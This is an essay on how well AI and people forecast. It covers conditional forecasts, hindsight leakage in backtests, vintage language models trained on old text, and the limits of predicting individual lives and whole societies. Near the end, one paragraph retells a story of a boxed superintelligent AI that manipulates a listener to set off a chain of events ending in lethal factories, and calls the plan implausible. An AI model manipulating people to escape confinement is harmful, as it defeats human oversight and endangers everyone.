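Planning usually requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if the central bank raises interest rates. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think that AI is still behind top superforecasters. Nobody has a good measure of the current gap yet, but the institute's experts are preparing a new benchmark.

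Conditional forecasts are difficult partly because of how the probabilities combine:

chance of B if A happens = chance of both A and B / chance of A

Suppose event A has a 5 percent chance and events A and B have a 2 percent chance of both happening, so B has a 40 percent chance if A happens. A forecaster who gets A's chance right but puts the chance of both at 3 percent is wrong by only one point, yet she would give B a 60 percent chance if A happens. Someone can therefore do well on ordinary questions and still give poor advice about unlikely but important events. Such mistakes are hard to detect because A usually doesn't happen.

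Once AI can forecast reliably under stated conditions, it could have an advantage over human teams. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, too many for a human team to forecast one by one but manageable for a machine. The AI could estimate a policy's effect by comparing its forecasts for combinations that differ only in that policy. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

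Progress in AI complicates any long-range forecast, since it may affect almost everything else. Astral Codex Ten says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Some experts regard these misses as one large correlated mistake. Others suspect that starting from the historical record, which usually works, fails when a field is changing this fast. The institute's experts also said that telling a forecasting system to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because the system raises its estimates without working out the consequences.

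### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, and that skilled people are already close to the best possible accuracy.

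No live test has yet refuted the prediction. The professionals were still slightly ahead of the bots in spring 2026, and AI has only matched people on ForecastBench. Neither comparison reports a separate result for geopolitics, the subject of the prediction. However, AI would also pass through parity if it were about to overtake people, and the bots' rapid improvement since 2025 shows no sign so far of a ceiling at the human level.

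The professionals may not have reached the limit of accuracy. They outscored the bots on 64 percent of the spring questions, but the average scores were almost equal because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the two teams made different mistakes, combining their forecasts should beat either team alone, which would be impossible if the professionals were already as accurate as possible. However, the bots' large wins might instead reflect bolder forecasts that happened to succeed, and 99 questions are too few to tell.

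The answer should become clearer in the next few years. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. Both projections cover questions on a mix of subjects, so AI could win overall by doing better on economics or sport while only matching the human forecasters on wars and elections.

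Election forecasts made in the last days are a poor test of the prediction. Even the least confident final forecast for the House in 2026 gave the winning side an 84 percent chance, so perfect foresight would have improved its Brier score by less than 0.03. Forecasts made a year ahead leave much more room to outperform trained people, but it would take many elections to show that an AI had done it.

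## Testing AI at long range with models that know only the past

Nobody can score a 25-year forecast made today until 2051, and by then the AI system that made it will be obsolete. To measure long-range skill sooner, researchers have to make an AI forecast from a past date and compare its answers with what has happened since. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal version of this test, which would remove everything an AI knows about modern events and then ask it to forecast them.

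Researchers can test an ordinary AI system with a **backtest**, in which it answers questions whose answers are already known but is meant to use only information from before the outcome. Backtests are routine in finance, where a simple trading rule contains no information about later prices. But a language model has usually been trained on text about the outcome. Researchers call it **leakage** when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster, and it inflates the score.

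### How ordinary backtests leak

Testing a model only on events after its training data ends avoids the most obvious leak. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) follows this rule because no test environment can remove what a model learned in training. But under this rule, a model whose data ends in January 2025 can be tested at the end of 2026 only on forecasts of less than two years.

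Forecasters also need news from the time, and searching for it leaks more later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined Google searches restricted to pages from before the forecast date. For 71 percent of 393 questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41 percent, at least one page revealed the answer. A model that read only leak-free pages had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always forecasting 50 percent, while reading pages with strong leaks improved its score to 0.10. Many pages leak because their owners updated them after the forecast date. Older pages have had more time to be updated, so the problem tends to be worse for the early forecast dates that a long-range test needs.

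A search can leak information about later events even when it returns only old pages, because those events affect which pages rank highest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently feature the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

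The same paper warns that including a question in a backtest can reveal its answer. Suppose a backtest run in 2026 asks whether a war will end before 2040. If the war were still going on, nobody could score the question yet, so its presence in the test shows that the war has ended. A forecaster who notices this can answer "yes" without knowing anything about the war.

### Telling a model to forget

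Some researchers have instead told models to answer as if it were an earlier date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. All nine could have read the outcomes of 201 questions during training, and none could have read those of the other 276. Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when all the questions were still open. A model that could do this should have forecast both sets about equally well.

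The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap in accuracy between the two sets. It closed 91 percent on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, which include many of the events that social forecasters care about. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy coverage of elections and similar events makes models' knowledge of them harder to suppress.

The later questions could also have been harder, which would explain the gap, but two checks count against this. Metaculus users' early forecasts scored almost the same on both sets, 0.232 and 0.243. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes could not have been in either model's training data, GPT-5.1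 did slightly better.

Reading a model's explanation doesn't reliably reveal whether it used hindsight. When the models had to reason step by step, fewer than 2 percent of their explanations referred to anything they weren't supposed to know, yet they still did too well on questions from their training period. The three models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the other six, 0.097 against 0.067. This is a particular problem for testing whether greater intelligence extends the prediction horizon, because better reasoners may seem to predict further ahead partly by making more use of hindsight.

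A model may be unable to follow the instruction because it doesn't know when each fact became public. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that language models mix up the first published version of an economic statistic with later revisions. For any given date, a model is likely to assume that some unreleased figures were already public.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a model's explanation into claims, checking the date of each, and basing the forecast only on those that pass. This should catch facts from the future that the model states. But if a language model still chooses the final probability, its unstated knowledge of the outcome may influence that choice.

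### A model from 1930

A more reliable solution is to build a **vintage language model**, which is trained only on text written before a chosen date. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans suggests using the COVID-19 pandemic to test a model whose training text ends in 2019. Researchers could ask it whether a pandemic would come, then give it the early evidence and see how well it predicted the following months.

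*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest vintage model its makers knew of in April 2026. The model has 13 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training. It was trained on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931.

Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated how surprising the wording was to talkie. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the **surprisal** of the word that actually follows is

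surprisal = −log₂(probability)

Suppose a model gives "peace" a probability of 1/2 and "war" a probability of 1/8 after "the nations are at". "Peace" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "war" has 3 bits. To compare descriptions of different lengths, the researchers add up the surprisal of all the words and divide by the length in bytes. An English character usually takes one byte, so a 60-character description with a total surprisal of 90 bits scores about 1.5 bits per byte.

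Talkie's average surprisal rises for events after 1930, most of all in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model could foresee something of the 1930s, less of the 1950s and nothing about the decades after that.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *A Language Model from 1913*. They built TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model with a training cutoff of 1913, and measured several models' surprisal on 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines. For the three vintage models they plotted, surprisal began to rise around each model's cutoff. It stayed flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model whose training data probably covered all the events. The rise therefore reflects the limits of the vintage models' training data, rather than later events being harder to describe in predictable words.

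### Why surprisal doesn't measure a prediction horizon

Surprisal measures how unexpected the wording is, which can be quite different from how unlikely the event seemed. A model could be confident that people would one day travel into space and still give a very low probability to the letters "NASA". Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, note that language changes as new words appear and old ones shift in meaning. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, models trained mostly on recent text sometimes did worse than chance at picking authentic period passages because they assigned modern wording a higher probability. In the test by Luo and colleagues, the scored text also includes the year of the event, so some of the rise in surprisal may come from dates that rarely appear in old books.

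Measuring a prediction horizon also requires a comparison with a forecast that takes no skill, which talkie's curve doesn't include. Levine and colleagues could add this comparison by writing descriptions of invented events in the same style and set in the same years. If real events of 1935 had lower surprisal than invented ones, the model would have predicted something about that year. The furthest year in which real events still had lower surprisal would be much closer to a prediction horizon.

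Some later facts also leaked into the training text. An earlier version of talkie could give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the released model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks would lower surprisal for the 1930s and 1940s, so they may help explain why the steepest rise comes only in the 1950s.

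Luo and colleagues found few leaks when they asked directly about later events. The conversational version of talkie could not correctly date and explain any of 1,025 events after its cutoff, though it gave some correct information about 0.9 percent of them. But it could date and explain only 34.5 percent of the events from before its cutoff, so this test can miss facts that are in the training text. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library catalogues that date a journal by its first issue, which let later volumes into the training text. Evans thinks that no filter can remove leakage completely, because which texts survive depends partly on what later generations cared about.

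The plateau is ambiguous too. Text from before 1931 may contain almost nothing that helps predict events after the 1960s, or surprisal may have little room to rise further, since even very strange news consists mostly of ordinary words in an ordinary order. Talkie might have lost all forecasting ability long before the plateau, with changing vocabulary causing the rest of the rise. Or it might have kept some ability after surprisal levelled off, such as predicting which countries were more likely to go to war.

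The answers talkie gives about the future may not be the best forecasts that could be made from its training text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie ruled out a second world war because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". For 2026 it predicted steamships that would link London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. A language model tends to continue text as the people who wrote it would have, so these answers may instead reflect what people often wrote.

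### How much hindsight helps in finance and economics

Economists have trained series of models with successive cutoffs to measure **look-ahead bias**, the error that later information introduces into a backtest. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such series, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, tested the conversational versions of ChronoGPT for leaks by giving them a list of three US presidents and asking for the next. No version correctly named a future president. This is some evidence against leakage but little evidence about foresight, because the models are weak. For example, the 1999 version gave Bill Clinton as the winner of the 2000 election, although the Constitution barred him from a third term.

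He and colleagues also used the models to judge company news and predict the next day's share returns. The resulting portfolio had a Sharpe ratio, or return relative to risk, of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for a modern model whose training data might have included later events. They concluded that at least 54 percent of the predictability is genuine. The rest could come from hindsight or from the modern model's greater ability. In a similar test in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), Kelly, Malamud and colleagues found that portfolios based on models trained only on earlier text did nearly as well as those based on models trained on the whole period.

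Training a model on data from after the forecast date can even make its forecasts worse. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models that learn from share returns instead of text. Some versions were trained only on data from before each forecast, others on later data as well, and both were given the same past returns. For forecasts of the US market one to twelve months ahead, the versions trained on later data did worse in 18 of 20 comparisons. But when the models had trained on shares from around the world, those versions did slightly better in the typical US comparison. Models of this kind learn general patterns more than particular events, and patterns from later years may not suit an earlier market.

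Hindsight is also easy to overestimate. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2 percent. Models that had seen few or none of the outcomes reached an AUC of up to 0.64, apparently because they associated certain periods with good or bad times. To show that it remembers the answers, a modern model therefore has to beat those models rather than the 0.5 of random guessing. Six of the seven modern models did better than the dated models that served as the main comparison. But hindsight had no detectable effect when Arunkumar and colleagues used the models' readings of central-bank documents to estimate growth in the current quarter. The error changed by a few percent, and the test could reliably detect only changes of about 9 percent or more.

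The size of the bias therefore depends on the question. It may be modest for daily share returns, but Li and colleagues found a large bias for politics, even when they told the model to forget. None of these studies looked more than about a year ahead, so a backtest of political forecasts at 10 or 25 years still needs models that have never read about the outcomes.

### A test with models of several sizes

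The most direct test would be to train vintage models of several sizes on the same text and score them on clear yes-or-no questions that resolved 1, 5, 10 and 25 years after the cutoff. With a cutoff at the end of 1930, the questions would be ones that resolved in 1931, 1935, 1940 and 1955. All the models would have the same information, but the larger ones would also use more computing power.

If larger models forecast better at 1 year but not at 10, that would suggest an intrinsic limit for anyone working from the same text, as it would with weather models. Levine and colleagues say they intend to measure how forecasting improves with model size and declines with distance. Nobody seems to have published such a result by late 2026, and the larger version of talkie that Levine's team hoped to release in the summer does not seem to have appeared.

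Researchers could already run parts of the test. The ChronoGPT model with a 1999 cutoff could now answer questions about events 25 years ahead, but the family comes in only one size, about 1.5 billion parameters. The models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* have up to 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 2013 onwards, so the earliest could be scored on predictions ten years ahead. Ranke-4B, which *Wieszcz-XIX* also lists, has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Several cutoffs are important because a single one tests only one stretch of history. Hundreds of questions about 1940 may depend on the same war, and a model that happened to expect that war would do well on all of them.

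The questions could also hint at the answers, since someone writing them today would naturally ask about Germany and Poland in 1939. It would be safer to ask the same question about every pair of neighbouring countries, much as the 25-year study of human forecasters asked about a list of possible nuclear powers. Because vocabulary changes, the researchers could word each question in language common in 1930 and compare the probabilities that a model gives to "yes" and "no" as answers.

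Leakage could falsely suggest that greater intelligence extends the horizon of prediction. If a few later facts slip into the training text, a larger model may recall more of them and so appear to predict further ahead. Luo and colleagues found leaks mainly in the larger vintage models, because the smaller ones could recall very little of anything. Researchers could test for this effect by planting invented "future" facts in the training text and measuring how well models of each size recall them.

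The test would also cover only modest levels of ability, because the supply of old text is limited. Evans estimates that a leading modern model might need 50 trillion words. Levine and colleagues expect to collect well over a trillion tokens, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Poor scans make the shortage worse. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on standard machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Evans suggests having a vintage model rewrite its own sources to produce more training text, but rewriting adds no new facts about the period.

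If larger vintage models predicted no better than smaller ones 25 years ahead, they might all be too weak, since even the best would be far less capable than the AI systems that now match superforecasters on short-range questions. An improvement would be more informative. Unless leaks caused it, it would show that text from before 1931 contained clues about the 1950s that weaker models had missed.

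## How well single lives and choices can be predicted

Election results, share prices and birth rates all come from the choices of many people. Forecasting society from its members requires predicting individuals. This has proved hard even with thousands of facts about each person, though language models now imitate people's survey answers fairly well.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, interviewing parents and later teachers and the children. In 2017, Matthew Salganik, who had also run the Music Lab experiments, and his co-organisers used the age 15 data for a contest before outsiders could see it. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik,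 Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the contest's results.

The 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They had 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, all from the child's first nine years. They also received the age-15 outcomes of half the families to train their models, and had to predict the outcomes of other families. This was easier than a real forecast, because a forecaster at the child's ninth birthday would have no age-15 outcomes to learn from.

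The organisers scored the predictions by R², the share of variance explained, as the Twitter study did. For a yes-or-no outcome, R² is the fraction by which the predictions reduce the Brier score obtained by always forecasting the base rate. Salganik and colleagues found that the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes.

The improvements over predicting the average are small. On a four-point grade scale, predicting the average grade for every child typically missed by 0.65 points, while the best team typically missed by 0.59. About 6 percent of the families had been evicted, so forecasting a 6 percent chance of eviction for every family gives a Brier score of 0.056. An R² of 0.05 lowers that score to 0.053.

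Complex methods predicted little better than a simple regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the same outcome, or a similar one, at age nine. The regression was only slightly less accurate than the best entry and beat many of the others. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the true outcomes. They all did badly on the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes, such as children with very high or very low grades.

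All the teams had the same records, so the Challenge can't show whether they had reached an intrinsic limit on prediction or just lacked the same information. Sara McLanahan, who led the Fragile Families study, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

### Why the predictions failed

To find out what the records had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues went back to 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They focused on school grades, and chose many of the children because their grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. The person leading each interview didn't know the child's grades or the prediction.

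Lundberg and colleagues divide the error of any prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people whose records are identical. Learning error is the squared gap between the prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose that half of the children with a certain record have a GPA of 2.3 and the other half 3.3, and that a model predicts 3.0 for all of them. The true average is 2.8, so the irreducible error is 0.25, the learning error is 0.04, and the total error is 0.29.

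Some of the irreducible error came from events after age nine. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood with married, employed parents. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began failing at school and eventually dropped out. Charles attended an online school and spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. The survey covered that term, when his grades averaged 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

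In other cases, the important facts already existed but nobody had recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided an address near a better school. Lola averaged 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. The survey recorded other facts too coarsely. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model predicted a grade of 2.71, and she got 1.25.

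Learning error arises because there are too few cases to show how so many variables combine. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have to estimate 500,500 numbers. The teams had grades for only 1,165 children.

The interviews can't show how much each cause contributed. Forty families are too few, and people who know how a life turned out can usually find an event that seems to explain it. Many other children must have lost a parent or played video games in the basement without getting bad grades. Lundberg and colleagues also found no small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

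### What a better predictor could recover

"Irreducible" error can't be reduced using those records alone, but it isn't an intrinsic limit as defined here, because richer data could reduce the error from missing and coarsely recorded facts. A long conversation with Lola's family when she was nine could have revealed the neighbour and the grandparents, and one with Hennessey might have shown how bad things were at home.

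In a published interview with the analyst Lauren Maffeo and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, Salganik said that another 13,000 variables might not help much, because going from four to about 13,000 had helped only a little. But with so few cases, no method could have learned to use most of those variables, whatever information they contained. Lundberg and colleagues explain that adding variables lowers irreducible error but can raise learning error unless the number of people grows too. Salganik said he didn't know what would happen with a million times more families.

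Greater intelligence could help most with learning error. Someone who already understands how family life affects schoolwork doesn't have to learn this from data on 1,165 children. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that human experts have such knowledge, and teams in the Challenge that let people help choose the variables gained almost nothing. A more capable predictor might find regularities that the experts have missed, but it would still need evidence for them.

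Events that haven't happened yet are the hardest obstacle. A predictor with her father's medical records might have given Bella a higher than average risk of losing him and lowered its forecast of her grades slightly. It could not have known he would die unless there were signs six years earlier. No records from age nine could have shown which term Charles would spend in the basement. His average over four years of school would have been easier to predict than his grades in one term, because a brief lapse would hardly have affected it.

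### Deaths in the Danish registers

Danish government registers cover far more people, about six million, and record their diagnoses, jobs, incomes and addresses by the day. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, used these records to train a model, life2vec. It works like a language model but processes events instead of words, representing a person's life as a series of short statements about a diagnosis, a pay rise or a move to another town.

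Life2vec used events from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would survive the next four years. Savcisens and colleagues measured its accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and what happened. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, and they corrected it for people whose fate was unknown, such as emigrants. Life2vec scored 0.41, 11 percent better than the comparison models, which included life insurers' mortality tables and simpler neural networks.

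They used this measure because few people die at these ages, and the plain share of correct predictions is misleading when an outcome is rare. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 people die within four years. Someone who predicts that everyone will survive is right 99 percent of the time and has learned nothing about who is at risk. A model with a coefficient of 0.41 might produce these results:

| | Died | Survived |
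|---|---|---|
| Model predicted death | 416 | 584 |
| Model predicted survival | 584 | 98,416 |

This model is right 98.8 percent of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that nobody would die. But 42 percent of the people it predicts will die do die, compared with 1 percent of the whole group, so its predictions provide a great deal of information about who is at risk.

A much less useful model can have the same coefficient. In a test group where half the people died, a model that correctly classified 70.5 percent of those who died and of those who survived would also score 0.41. Applied to the 100,000 people above, it would predict death for nearly 30,000, of whom only about 2 percent would die. To judge how accurately a model predicts a rare outcome, we need to know how common the outcome was in the test group and how many false alarms the model gave.

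Savcisens and colleagues' result is closer to those of the Fragile Families Challenge than they suggest. They contrast the two and say that detailed data make accurate predictions of individual lives possible. Squaring their correlation of 0.41 gives 0.17 as the share of variance explained, slightly less than the Challenge's best R² for school grades. The comparison is rough because a yes-or-no prediction discards the model's finer estimates of risk. Rare outcomes are also usually harder to predict, and 0.17 is much better than any team managed for eviction.

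Signs of a coming death also tend to appear earlier than signs of a coming eviction. Some of the people who died were probably already ill in 2015, and the model did better on people with more medical events in their records. Doctors also forecast from medical histories, so this isn't a fault. But the result may depend on processes already under way, so we can't assume that the same registers would predict job losses or divorces equally well.

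Life2vec also predicted people's answers to four questions about how outgoing they were. It did better than a simpler neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Savcisens and colleagues conclude that much of the model's versatility comes from the data rather than its design.

### Imitating a named person

A language model already has general knowledge about people, so it may need fewer cases to learn from. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a model could imitate individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered standard surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave each person's interview to a language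 model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's latest version) and told it to answer the surveys as that person would.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the surveys again two weeks later. These are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| Prediction based on | Answers matched |
|---|---|
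| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| The person's age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the participants' own consistency. By this measure, the best simulation scores 92 percent, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75 percent. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that guess and the participants' own consistency a simulation closes. Simulations based on the interview close half of the gap, those based on the interview and survey together close two thirds, and those based on demographic facts close only about 5 percent.

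A better simulation could, however, agree with people more often than they agree with themselves. Suppose a woman gives one answer 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time, depending on her mood. Her answers on two occasions will match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a predictor that always chose her usual answer would be right 80 percent of the time.

In a rough comparison from the study, knowing more about a person helped much more than using a more capable model. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 interviews and survey answers instead of demographic facts improved its accuracy by 12.4 points. Given the same interviews and survey answers, the smaller model Qwen3.5-27B matched 69.0 percent of the answers, only 3.8 points less than Claude. But more information of the same kind soon stopped helping much, since a random fifth of each interview was enough for 67.1 percent.

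The interviews did not help predict choices in the economic games, where participants decided how much money to share with strangers or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 when based on demographic facts and by 0.29 when based on interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulations tended to choose what would earn the most money, while real people were less calculating. Park and colleagues suggest that people's descriptions of their values may not show how they will act when money or reputation is at stake.

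### Digital twins and new questions

Companies sell similar simulations as **digital twins**, language models that have detailed information about one real person and answer on that person's behalf. An earlier version of Park and colleagues' study reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent, and investors put $100 million into a start-up based on the work.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on new questions from many areas of social science. Each twin had one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and other subjects. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain news article or apply for a certain job.

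The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, on a measure where a perfect answer scores 1 and an answer one step off on a seven-step scale scores 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629, and a language model given no information about the person scored 0.734. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, so giving the twins hundreds of the person's other answers made no clear difference.

The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20 with the full information and 0.145 with demographics alone. The twins' answers therefore gave some indication of who would answer higher or lower than others, but a correlation of 0.20 explains only about 4 percent of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied too little from person to person and relied too much on stereotypes.

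Part of the contrast with Park and colleagues' results comes from the questions. Someone's views on abortion are a good clue to her views on other moral issues, and the General Social Survey covers many related attitudes. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interviews, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A personality test is a much weaker clue to whether someone would share a particular article. The two groups also used different models and measures, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the contrast.

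Park and colleagues repeated some of Peng and colleagues' tests on their own data. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a model given no information about the person 75 percent of the time, but with the person only 61 percent of the time. With interviews and surveys, agreement with the person rose to 73 percent, while agreement with that model fell to 64 percent. So detailed information can make a simulation resemble a particular person, at least on questions close to what that person has talked about.

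### Answers this month and conduct in ten years

A simulation that imitates someone's survey answers infers what she already thinks rather than forecasting her life, because hardly any time passes between the interview and the survey. This could improve a forecaster's picture of the present, but it doesn't extend the prediction horizon.

To be useful in a forecast, the simulation would also have to be more accurate than assuming that people don't change. A forecaster who already had someone's answers could repeat them and be right 79.5 percent of the time after two weeks, compared with 72.8 percent for the best simulation. Repeating old answers gets less accurate as the years pass, but a simulation based on an old interview also gets out of date. It would improve on repetition only if it could identify who was likely to change and in which direction.

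Lundberg and colleagues expect life outcomes to be easier to predict when an earlier value of the same outcome is a good guide, or when the forecast looks only a day or so ahead. Many habits can be predicted from past behavior. Someone who has voted for the same party for thirty years will probably do so again, but predicting that takes little intelligence.

Outside events often change people's lives. A perfect simulation of Bella at age nine would have answered every question as she did, but it could not have predicted her father's death. Forecasting her grades at 15 would also have required simulating her parents' health, her school and her friends, and errors in each simulation would have affected the others.

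Researchers could test how quickly these simulations go out of date by keeping them unchanged and surveying the same people again in five and ten years, asking what they had done as well as what they thought. The simulations would have to predict the new answers better than either guessing the most common answer or repeating each person's earlier one. Park and colleagues had their interviews by 2024, so they could run the five-year test in 2029. They could also give the old interviews to newer models to see whether a more capable predictor could find signs of later changes that the earlier models had missed, provided that the newer models hadn't learned from other sources how society had changed since the interviews.

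## Whether modelling persons predicts society better than modelling aggregates

An **aggregate model** predicts a group quantity, such as a vote share or a growth rate, from other group quantities. A **person-level model** predicts what each person will do and adds up the results. Even the best predictions of individual lives are often wrong, but a forecaster can misjudge many people and still be right about the group. How much person-level modelling helps depends mainly on how many people decide the outcome and how strongly they affect one another.

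### The case for modelling persons

In 1945, American planners had Kyoto near the top of their list of targets for the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had visited the city with his wife in the 1920s and insisted on sparing it. Nobody could have predicted this from statistics about armies or economies, but someone who knew Stimson well might have. Aeon's *Without chaos theory social science will never understand the world* tells this story and also describes how the crew carrying the second bomb found their target, Kokura, hidden by clouds and flew on to Nagasaki, which nobody could have predicted by studying the people in charge.

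The economist Robert Lucas made a more general argument in 1976, known as the Lucas critique. Relations between aggregates reflect how people behaved under the policies of the time, so they can break down when policy changes. In the 1960s, for example, it seemed from the data that countries could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Once inflation rose, workers and firms came to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. Lucas wanted economists to model people's preferences and expectations instead, because a change of policy should affect preferences less than it affects correlations between aggregates.

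With AI, both arguments could apply on a much larger scale. An analyst can study a few leaders closely, while an AI system could in principle model every minister, general and voter. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the AI history *Machines Who Think*, predicted on the website Edge that new social models would soon explain how groups and nations behave by including individual motives as well as group goals. She didn't expect exact predictions, because she thought collective behaviour was too complex.

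AI Impacts retells a story in which a superintelligent AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person he meets, starting a chain of events that ends with factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this kind of plan ridiculous because chaos would make the outcome unpredictable somewhere along the chain. It finds chaos at least possible on nearly every scale relevant to human behaviour, from the brain to whole societies, but accepts that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance.

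### When individual errors cancel

Suppose that 10,001 people vote independently and that each has a 52 percent chance of choosing candidate A. A forecaster who predicts that a given voter will choose A will be right only 52 percent of the time, but A is nearly certain to win the election. Her expected share of the vote is 52 percent, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so she would lose about three elections in 100,000.

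Real voters also react to the same events. Suppose that a shared shock, such as a recession or a scandal, raises or lowers everyone's chance of choosing A by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then

chance that A wins = Φ(2 / √(3² + 0.5²)) = Φ(0.66) ≈ 74 percent

The 2 is the gap between A's expected share and 50 percent, the 3 is the spread from the shock, and the 0.5 is the spread from individual chance. Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is at most x standard deviations above its average. With ten million voters, the 0.5 would fall almost to zero, but A's chance of winning would rise only to 75 percent.

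Suppose the forecaster gets an excellent person-level model, from which she learns that half the voters have a 92 percent chance of choosing A and the other half a 12 percent chance. She can now predict 90 percent of individual votes correctly instead of 52 percent. But the average is still 52 percent and the shock is still unknown, so A's chance of winning rises only from 74.5 to 74.6 percent, and her expected Brier score stays at 0.19. If she had learned nothing about individuals but could foresee half of the shock's variance, her expected score would fall to 0.13.

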